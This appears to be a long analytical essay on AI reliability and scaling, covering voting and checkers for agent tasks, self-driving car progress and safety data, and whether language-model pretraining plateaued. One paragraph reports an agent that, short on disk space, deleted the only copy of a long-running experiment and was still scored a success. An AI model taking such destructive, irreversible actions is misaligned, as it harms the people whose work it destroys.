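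If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, and votes are independent, the chance that voting gets a step right is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where *p* is the model's success rate and *k* is the required lead. The model got about one move in 1,000 wrong, so without voting it had practically no chance of finishing. With a lead of three, the formula gives about one wrong move in a billion, or a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle. The system solved it without an error. The cost per move grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks remain affordable.

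Voting works only if the model is right more often than wrong and does not keep making the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues sampled 10,000 moves twice and found none that the model got wrong both times, but in the full run one move still took 18 rounds of voting. Sinha and colleagues had little success with voting in their own task. One difference is that their model saw its earlier answers, which could push every vote towards the same mistake. They got better results when they removed most of the history.

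The puzzle also came with a complete strategy and a natural division into steps, and a short conventional program can solve it. Few real projects are so well defined, and finding the right steps may be the hardest part of the work.

A trained checker can help with less orderly work. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to recognise mistakes and used it to choose the best of several attempts by an agent. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a test of computer use, which nearly halved the failures. The gains were smaller in programming (75.6% to 78.0%) and biology (50.1% to 53.2%). Larger models without this training were poor checkers, and the best found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs.

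How reliable checking can make a model depends partly on the task. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, distinguishes tasks by whether the information given to a model determines the right answer. It does in arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programming, so perfect reliability is possible in principle. In medical diagnosis, some of the information may be missing, but further tests can supply it. In creative writing, readers disagree about what is good, so no amount of information determines the right answer. Majumdar also proves that occasional checks by a perfect verifier can limit the build-up of errors in long outputs. These results do not establish how much it would cost to achieve such reliability.

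Retrying does not help if the first failure does lasting damage. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished its assigned task, and the benchmark counted the run as a success.

### When steady improvement looks like a stall

Suppose a system starts with a 90% success rate on each step, and its failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of training data. If its developers quadruple the data every year, the failure rate halves every year.

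| Year | Failure rate | Success rate | Steps finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 7 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 27 |
| 4 | 0.63% | 99.4% | 111 |
| 6 | 0.16% | 99.84% | 443 |
| 8 | 0.04% | 99.96% | 1,774 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 7,097 |

For a job that requires 99.99% success on each step, the system doesn't become reliable enough until the tenth year. Its success rate rises by 7.5 points in the first two years and by only 0.03 points in the last two, so progress seems to have levelled off just before the system becomes usable. For someone who can tolerate failure on half of their long tasks, the length of task the same system can handle quadruples every two years.

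Progress appears to stall in jobs where the required reliability is far above the starting point, a system that falls short has little value, and nobody can easily catch or undo its mistakes. Driving a car with nobody ready to take over is a clear case, but assisting a programmer is not, because the programmer can review the work and discard the bad parts. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* makes the same distinction. Moderate reliability may be enough for an assistant, but an agent that handles refunds unsupervised and fails unpredictably 10% of the time is unacceptable.

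The Princeton researchers found that agents' accuracy had risen steadily over 24 months while their reliability had improved only slightly. Their reliability score combines how consistently an agent performs when it repeats a task, how well it predicts its own failures, and how well it copes with changes such as a reworded request. Of the 15 agents they tested, the lowest-ranked scored 16.7% for accuracy and 0.69 out of 1 for reliability, and the top-ranked scored 74.6% and 0.87. The top-ranked agent's gap to a perfect score was 70% smaller than the lowest-ranked agent's for accuracy and 58% smaller for reliability. Reliability still lags on this measure, but by less than in the raw scores.

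Researchers have to track the failure rate itself, preferably on a logarithmic axis, to distinguish a slow approach to a threshold from a real plateau. In the table, the failure rate falls by the same percentage every year, which makes a straight line on that axis. If some failures had a cause that more data couldn't remove, the line would bend and flatten, perhaps above the 0.01% that the job allows. Such a bend is hard to see early on because very reliable systems produce few failures to count. At a failure rate of 0.01%, researchers need about 100,000 attempts to observe ten failures.

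## Autonomous driving, the main example of a plateau

Self-driving cars arrived years later than their developers had promised, and most people still can't ride in one. The delay looked like a plateau for a long time, though several of its causes had little to do with neural networks. Researchers who measured driving networks directly found that they kept improving with more data and compute, and by 2026 Waymo's cars were having far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities.

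### Ten years of missed predictions

Impressive demonstrations came early. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the pedals. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in a Google car without a steering wheel, and confident forecasts followed.

| Year | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
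| 2015 | Elon Musk of Tesla expected complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla's driverless passenger service began in 2026 |
| 2016 | Ford promised a ride-hailing car without a steering wheel or pedals by 2021 | Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, shut down in 2022 |
| 2016 | Lyft's president expected most Lyft rides to be in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
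| 2019 | Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had about 1,300 in December 2026 |

Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, takes the last figure from a tracker that relies partly on crowdsourced data.

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, got further than most companies and was selling driverless rides in San Francisco by 2023. That October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

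Andrej Karpathy made the best-informed case for pessimism in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He recalled a flawless ride in a Google car about a decade earlier and called the work since a "march of nines", in which every extra nine of reliability takes as much work as the one before. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there. He also argued that driverless services had moved the human helpers to remote centres where passengers can't see them, and that the services were not yet economical.

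Karpathy was describing progress that takes a long time, not a plateau. If each nine takes the same amount of work, errors fall much faster than they would under a power law. But he was counting all engineering work, including new sensors and methods, so we can't infer from his remark how much a fixed method gains from more data.

### How safe a car has to be

American roads had 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2023, or about one every 79 million miles, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. That rate includes deaths caused by drunk and exhausted drivers. A developer has to drive a car a very long way to show that it is at least this safe.

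If deaths occur at random at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

e^(−rn)

For 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, this chance must be no more than 5%, which requires *n* = 3/*r*. Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

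By the same formula, a faultless 100-mile demonstration shows only that the car fails fewer than about three times per 100 miles. The table shows how much a developer must still improve a much better car, one that fails once every 1,000 miles.

| Event | How often human drivers have one | Halvings of the failure rate needed to match them |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | Every 265,000 miles | 8 |
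| Crash in which an airbag deploys | Every 620,000 miles | 9 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | Every 4.8 million miles | 12 |
| Death | Every 79 million miles | 16 |

Waymo uses the first three rates as benchmarks for the city streets where its cars operate. A developer who halved the failure rate every year would match human drivers on injury crashes after eight years and on deaths after 16. The real wait is shorter because most failures don't hurt anyone, but a decade can still pass between a good demonstration and a public service even when improvement is fast and steady.

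California's disengagement reports look like a direct record of this climb. The state required companies to report each time a test car handed control to its safety driver or the driver took over. Waymo reported one disengagement every 1,244 miles in its first report, for 2015, and one about every 30,000 miles in 2020, so the average distance between them doubled roughly every 13 months. In 2021 it fell to about 8,000 miles, but Waymo was then expanding its tests in San Francisco, where driving is harder, so the fall is poor evidence that the software had got worse.

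The earlier rise is not much more reliable, so the disengagement reports can't show whether progress slowed. Companies had some freedom to decide which disengagements to report, cautious safety drivers take over more often, and a company can improve its figure by testing on easy roads. The reports also leave out driving with nobody at the wheel.

### What the scaling studies measured

Controlled experiments avoid these problems. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Waymo that used 447,000 hours of human driving, covering 5.6 million miles. Each network received five seconds of a traffic scene, including the road layout, the traffic lights and the movements of nearby road users. It then predicted how eight of them would move over the next 11 seconds. The networks predicted movement in small discrete steps, much as a language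 model predicts tokens, so the researchers could use the same cross-entropy loss.

Researchers trained 84 transformers with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, at seven levels of training compute spanning more than a hundredfold range. With the best network size at each level, the loss fell as a power law of compute. The best size grew as compute^0.63 and the best number of training examples as compute^0.44. A developer with ten times the compute would therefore do best with a network about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples.

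The best driving networks had about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the best language models trained with the same compute, and needed far more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so it takes a lot of data, mostly of cars going straight ahead, to include enough unusual manoeuvres. Driving may also require less stored knowledge than language. The small size is useful because a car has to run the network on its own computer and react quickly.

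The loss curve bent slightly, and a power law with a floor fitted it much better than one without. That could mean the networks were nearing a limit, but Baniodeh and colleagues mainly suspect that the bend came from too little data, overlapping training examples and a simplified description of each scene. Even if the loss does have a floor, safety could still improve after the loss reaches it, because a driver can slow down for a pedestrian without knowing exactly when the pedestrian will step off the kerb.

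To find out whether a lower loss meant better driving, the researchers briefly retrained the networks to plan a route for one car and tested them in a simulator. Each test lasted 30 seconds, and the other road users were either replayed from recordings or simulated. A network failed a test if its car collided, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose, again along a curve with a floor. Earlier studies, which compared networks of different designs, had often found that networks with better predictions did not drive better. The networks in this study differed mainly in scale.

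The study has no data on real-road crashes. Its failure count combines simulated collisions with driving that was merely too timid or too pushy, so it can't be turned into a crash rate. The range of compute was also too narrow to establish that simulated driving follows a power law. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* presents the results as the first sign that more data and compute can improve real-world driving. That is a plausible guess, but the researchers did not test it.

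Huang, Wolff and colleagues at Cruise ran a similar study, *DriveGPT* (2025), in which they trained networks with 1.5 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 120 million examples of human driving. The loss fell as data^(−0.102), so halving it would take about 900 times the data. With 42 million examples, increasing the network size beyond 12 million parameters brought no further improvement. With all 120 million examples, that limit rose to 94 million parameters. Baidu's speech networks had behaved the same way, with the gains from increasing either data or network size levelling off until the researchers increased the other.

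The networks' planned routes improved much faster than the loss, which had an exponent of only 0.102. The table gives each result as a percentage of its value with the smallest dataset. The loss column comes from the fitted curve, and the other two come from tests of a network with 26 million parameters.

| Training examples | Loss | Planned routes that left the road | Planned routes that hit another road user |
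|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 21 million | 79% | 33% | 27% |
| 85 million | 69% | 24% | 22% |
| 120 million | 67% | 20% | 20% |

When the loss fell by a third, planned collisions fell by 80%. Returns still diminished, since the first tenfold increase in data removed 73% of these collisions and the next sixfold increase removed only 27% of those that remained. Huang and colleagues also used a small version of the network to drive a real car through dense city traffic. They give examples of it handling obstacles such as double-parked vehicles, but no failure rate.

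Neither study found a point at which more data stopped helping. Cruise's researchers concluded that data was still the main bottleneck. General Motors closed the business because it was no longer willing to keep paying for more, not because the networks had stopped learning.

### The record on the road

Waymo's driverless service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. By September 2026 it covered 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They drove about 50 million of those miles from April to June, roughly as many as in the four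 years from 2021 to 2024.

The cars have also been much safer than human drivers. In March 2026 Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same conditions. The figure rose to 94% in Waymo's June 2026 update, and to 95% in its data up to the end of that month. The 95% figure corresponds to about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

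Waymo produced these figures itself, but independent researchers have reached similar ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, checked crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people over about 50 million miles. This reduction was smaller than Waymo's partly because IIHS included crashes that damaged only property. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's 82%. The cars had 35% fewer crashes than people in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

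Waymo's three analyses in 2026 all found an 82% reduction in injury crashes. Each analysis includes all the earlier miles, so recent improvement hardly affects the figure, and its staying the same is weak evidence of a new plateau. The reduction is smaller for rear-end crashes than for crashes at intersections. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. According to Smart Cities Dive, IIHS found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Waymo's software can do little about an inattentive driver behind, so the number of injury crashes has something like an irreducible loss.

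Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. Waymo's total mileage is very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. Waymo's cars had been involved in at least two fatal crashes by then, both of which began when someone else hit a Waymo from behind. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance.

Waymo also excludes freeways from the comparison, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. Neither the crash data nor the scaling studies show how well the cars would drive on an unmapped mountain road.

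Rides have grown less steadily than miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggests that Waymo could reach a million by early 2026 if this growth continued. In February 2026 Waymo was giving about 400,000 a week. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that rides in California, Waymo's largest market, fell by 3% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Rides in the state then recovered to a record 357,000 a week in September, about 50% more than a year earlier.

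The driving was probably improving that summer, although a chart of the rides would show a plateau. Waymo's collisions in California fell from 291 to 201 in the third quarter, even though its cars drove 18% further. Counting even the lightest contact, the cars had 6.0 collisions per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters. Waymo's problem was instead that its cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger.

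### Remote help and recent failures

The same California data show how often Waymo's cars rely on the hidden helpers Karpathy described. The cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles, and the rate per mile had not improved since the previous quarter. By this measure, the cars are much less independent than their crash record suggests.

However, these stops require little human work. There were about 1,760 a day, in a service that gave about 44,000 rides a day. If each stop took five minutes of someone's time, about six people on duty around the clock could handle an average day. Real centres need more staff to cover busy periods, but far fewer than one person per car.

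An average failure rate gives little warning of events in which one unusual cause makes many cars fail together. In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and cars blocked the streets while they waited.

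Waymo cars also had trouble with stopped school buses, though a person can learn the rule from a single sentence. Austin's school district recorded about 20 cases in which the cars illegally passed stopped buses, some after Waymo had changed its software to prevent this. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. CBT News reports repeated recalls and continued federal scrutiny as Waymo expanded into new cities.

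### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and human supervisors on board. Progress was slow at first. More than a year later, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, could say only that the Austin fleet seemed to be running without supervisors. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that the distance driven unsupervised then rose from 380,000 miles in late July 2026 to more than a million by 3 September.

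IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) lists seven cities in Texas and Florida where Tesla had driverless cars by November. On 2 December Tesla announced that it had reached 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out that it was unclear whether this figure included miles driven with a supervisor.

Outsiders know little about how safe driverless cars are. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not disclose their driverless mileage in the same way. A million miles would also be too few to judge safety, because human drivers have about four injury crashes in that distance and a serious one only about every five million miles.

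Tesla originally promised a car that owners could buy and leave to drive itself. Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company began selling its two-seat car, which has no steering wheel or pedals. A month earlier, Dow's *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (2026) had warned that buyers would not be able to use it. The predictions of 2015 have still not come true for private cars.

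In China, Baidu's Apollo Go gave 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week, a similar scale to Waymo's. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless services. These companies publish far less about their crashes than Waymo does, so their record is better evidence that driverless taxis can operate at scale than that they are safer than human drivers.

### What held the cars back

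The delay had at least seven causes. Some are properties of neural networks, and others would have affected any kind of driving software.

| Cause | Example | A fact about neural networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Falling returns to data | Cruise's network needed 55 times the data to cut planned collisions by 80% | Yes |
| Trouble with unfamiliar situations | Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses | Largely |
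| Driving rules written by hand | Tesla relied on them until 2024 | No |
| The safety threshold | Human drivers cause one death every 79 million miles | No |
| Limited computing power in the car | Cruise tested its 8-million-parameter network on the road, not its largest | Partly |
| Sensors, maps and money | General Motors gave up after more than $10 billion | No |
| Regulation | California suspended Cruise's permits | No |

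People who treat self-driving cars as a test of neural networks often overlook how much the cars relied on hand-written rules. For much of the 2010s, developers used networks mainly to recognise objects, while engineers wrote much of the code that decided what the car should do. Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of such code with neural networks only in the software version that reached customers in early 2024. Hand-written code therefore accounts for part of the slow progress before then.

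Developers still disagree about how much to leave to the networks. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that relying on a single network to do everything introduces risks, because even the best AI models still make things up and a moving car has no "refresh" button. Waymo combines cameras with other sensors, and calls this combination indispensable in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo also regards Tesla's approach, which is to try to turn a driver-assistance system into a fully autonomous one, as a "false summit", according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. Waymo has a commercial interest in this view. If Tesla's cars eventually match Waymo's safety record, the extra sensors will have been one way to reach that record sooner.

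The computing limit comes partly from the networks themselves, since larger ones take longer to run and a car has to react quickly. Cruise's 8-million-parameter network produced a plan in under 50 milliseconds on one graphics processor. But better hardware eases this limit. Waymo has designed its own chip to shorten its cars' reaction time. Tesla has to support about 4 million cars with an older chip. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, Musk blamed that chip in December 2026, saying it had one eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth.

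Regulation affected where the cars could operate more than how well they drove. Kothari notes that most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser than in most other states. Waymo's permitted area in California grew to 18 counties in August 2026 because the state approved an expansion, not because the company's networks had improved as sharply.

Nobody has measured how many years each cause added. The falling returns and the trouble with unfamiliar situations are real weaknesses of neural networks, and the safety threshold made both much more serious than they would be in a job that tolerates mistakes. But the first premise of the argument, that driving networks levelled off before they were good enough for the job, is false for taxi services on mapped city streets. It could still be true of driving anywhere and in any weather, which IIHS notes no car can yet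 do.

How quickly Waymo opens new cities is a useful test of the broader claim, because a network that merely memorised its streets would need about as long for each new city as for the last. Waymo opened its second public service, in San Francisco, two years after its first, in Phoenix. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the same time.

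## Whether pretraining of language models has levelled off

For a language model, the nearest equivalent to crashes per mile is its pretraining loss on text it hasn't seen before. A falling loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model, but loss doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmark scores do, and researchers have tracked it since before ChatGPT. Until late 2026 the largest developers kept their recent figures secret. The records they then published show that OpenAI's loss barely improved between 2023 and late 2025 and then fell several times faster, while Anthropic's kept falling.

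### The curve of 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, as long as nothing else was in short supply. The exponents were small (0.076, 0.095 and 0.05), but some of the trends held over a range of more than ten-millionfold.

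Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between network size and training data. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the network about 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, was consistent with this advice.

The same paper contains an early forecast of a plateau. Data grows so slowly under this recipe that the compute trend eventually predicts a lower loss than the data could support. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that this would happen at roughly 10²⁴ operations, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, where the loss would be about 1.7. They conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance around that point, and warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Outside estimates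 put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 20 times the predicted limit, though developers had changed the recipe by then.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind made the change in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. One of their three methods was to fit a formula to all the results:

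L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss caused by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss caused by limited data.

DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher roughly according to the 2020 recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and almost five times as much text. The table shows the results of their formula for both models, a network of GPT-3's size, and an imaginary network of unlimited size.

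| Network | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's size | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Unlimited size | No limit | 300 billion | 0 | 0.251 | 1.941 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Going from GPT-3's size to Gopher's takes 60% more compute and lowers the loss by only 0.009. A developer who kept enlarging networks on 300 billion tokens would have had good reason to think that progress had levelled off. By this formula, no network trained on that many tokens, however large, would have matched Chinchilla. Chinchilla also did better on practical tests, scoring 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher.

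The 1.69 is the floor and, if the formula is right, measures how unpredictable the text itself is. A model with that loss would typically give the correct next token a probability of 18% (e^−1.69), against 14% for Chinchilla. The number applies only to DeepMind's text and the way DeepMind split it into tokens, so it isn't a constant of the English language. It also comes from extrapolating far beyond any model that existed at the time.

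One compute budget has to cover both parameters and data, so the returns to compute are lower than either exponent suggests. When the two grow in the best proportion, the loss above the floor falls as compute^(−0.15), and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. This is far less than the factor of a million implied by the 2020 exponent of 0.05, which came from a formula without a floor.

### How firm the formula is

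Other researchers soon found a mistake in the fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues read the results of about 240 training runs off one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the same kind of formula again. They noticed that the original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 runs. DeepMind's fitting software had apparently stopped before it found the best answer. The new fit was

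L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

| | Original fit | New fit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Gopher's loss | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla's loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Chinchilla's loss above the floor | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Compute needed to halve the loss above the floor | 91 times | 49 times |

The two fits give nearly the same loss for existing models but different estimates of how much improvement is left. Correcting the mistake cut the estimated loss that Chinchilla's successors could still eliminate by more than a third, and reduced the estimated compute needed to eliminate the rest. The new formula also contradicts the claim about networks of unlimited size, because it predicts that a network trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla with about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times the compute. The advice to use more data stands, but neither estimate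 of the minimum loss is reliable enough to forecast where language models will stop improving.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the 2020 recipe had gone wrong because of the schedule by which the training program shrinks its steps. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the old recipe and found that changing the schedule was not essential to getting the new one. The researchers got the new recipe by counting the compute used by the network's last layer, shortening the warm-up period at the start of training, and tuning the settings separately for each model size. These details of small experiments had influenced how companies spent their budgets on very large ones.

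### The plateau claims of 2024

By April 2024 OpenAI had gone more than a year without a clear successor to GPT-4. Several other companies had caught up with GPT-4, but none had moved far ahead of it. That month Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argued in a post that language models were reaching a point of diminishing returns. In a second post that November, he said this had been confirmed.

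Between the two posts, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more careful argument in *AI scaling myths* (2024). They pointed out that scaling laws forecast how well a model predicts text, while users care about what the model can do. No law guarantees that new abilities will keep appearing as the loss falls. They also expected companies to run short of good training data, and noted that companies were already competing to make models smaller and cheaper.

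Marcus's second post followed a report in The Information that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told a conference audience that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He said that computing power was growing but the supply of training data was not, because there is only one internet.

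Their claims differed. Sutskever expected an input to run out, while Marcus thought the method was already failing with the inputs it had. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly objected to other people's certainty, and in a later article with Benedikt Ströbl, they wrote that it was premature to declare scaling dead.

Outsiders had little evidence about whether pretraining had levelled off. Press reports relied on unnamed employees, and benchmark scores were a poor guide because GPT-4 had already scored 86% on MMLU, not far below the highest score realistically possible on that test. None of the companies published the loss of their newest models, which would have been the best evidence.

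### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The company described it as its largest model so far, and charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, its standard model. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI, estimated that GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. He found it slightly better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to.

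GPT-4.5 improved substantially on GPT-4o in some tests. It correctly answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions, against 38.2% for GPT-4o, and 71.4% of a set of graduate-level science questions, against 53.6%. But a smaller and much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length did better on the science questions and far better at mathematics. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers that July.

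GPT-4.5's loss became public more than a year later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives approximate losses on OpenAI's test of 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5, a fall of about 3%. The Chinchilla formula predicts a fall of just under 4% from a tenfold increase in a Chinchilla-sized compute budget. The comparison is rough, because the texts and the scale differ and the tenfold figure is an outside estimate. Still, GPT-4.5 seems to have disappointed people even though its small reduction in loss was about what scaling laws predict for the extra compute.

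### OpenAI's published curve

OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a network to compress a huge body of text. Compression and prediction are equivalent here, since a better predictor can store the same text in fewer bits. A loss of 0.90, for example, corresponds to about 1.3 bits per token. Pachocki therefore wants to track how well each base model (the network after pretraining) predicts text.

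OpenAI tested 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had held out of their training. It reported each model's loss, also called log-perplexity.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. By this fit, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

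The factor of seven is imprecise, because a dozen data points can't determine the date of a break and two slopes very exactly. METR later gave a range of roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss, and that the loss starts to improve again with GPT-5.3. By this measure, OpenAI's standard base models hardly improved from 2023 to the end of 2025, so the slowdown that Marcus and the unnamed employees described was real. Most of the progress that users noticed in those years came from later stages of training.

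GPT-4.5's loss was well below those of other models released around the same time, and about the same as that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. So OpenAI knew how to build a better predictor in early 2025, but didn't use one for its main products. The models on the flat stretch are also not independent attempts at better pretraining. oaoage puts the losses of the reasoning models o1 and o3 at about 0.904 and 0.902, almost exactly the same as GPT-4o's, probably because OpenAI built all three on much the same pretrained network. A series of models with similar losses may therefore show only that a company kept reusing a base model.

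### Whether the break is an artefact

Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve came from the way OpenAI measured it. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with about twice as many different tokens, which usually cuts the same text into fewer tokens. Each token then contains more text and is harder to predict.

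Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 270, spread over 300 tokens, or 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the file into 285 tokens and the model predicts the file exactly as well as before, the loss per token rises to 0.95. This increase of 0.05 is as large as two years of progress at the earlier rate. Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, but Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change.

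A tokenizer change that was not corrected for would have made GPT-4o and its successors look worse compared with GPT-4 than they were, so some of the stall between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 might not be real. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again, with the opposite effect.

The dates are also uncertain. OpenAI's chart plots models by when the company released or evaluated them, and pretraining can finish months before release. The steep stretch is so short that small shifts in these dates noticeably change its slope. If the improvement since the break took 11 months instead of nine, the later slope would be 0.13 a year, still about six times the earlier one.

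OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of held-out data. This matters less for comparing models, because they all predicted the same code. An unusually hard sample would be hard for all of them, so the differences between their scores are more reliable than the scores themselves. A small sample would distort the comparison more if it contained an unusual kind of code that newer models have learned to handle for some incidental reason.

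Ord also objected that OpenAI tested only code. Recent models train on more code than older ones did, so they could get better at predicting code without improving at anything else. The best available check is Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the loss of 19 openly released models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for their different tokenizers. Models that predicted one kind of text well also predicted the others well, so he concluded that the choice of code probably makes little difference.

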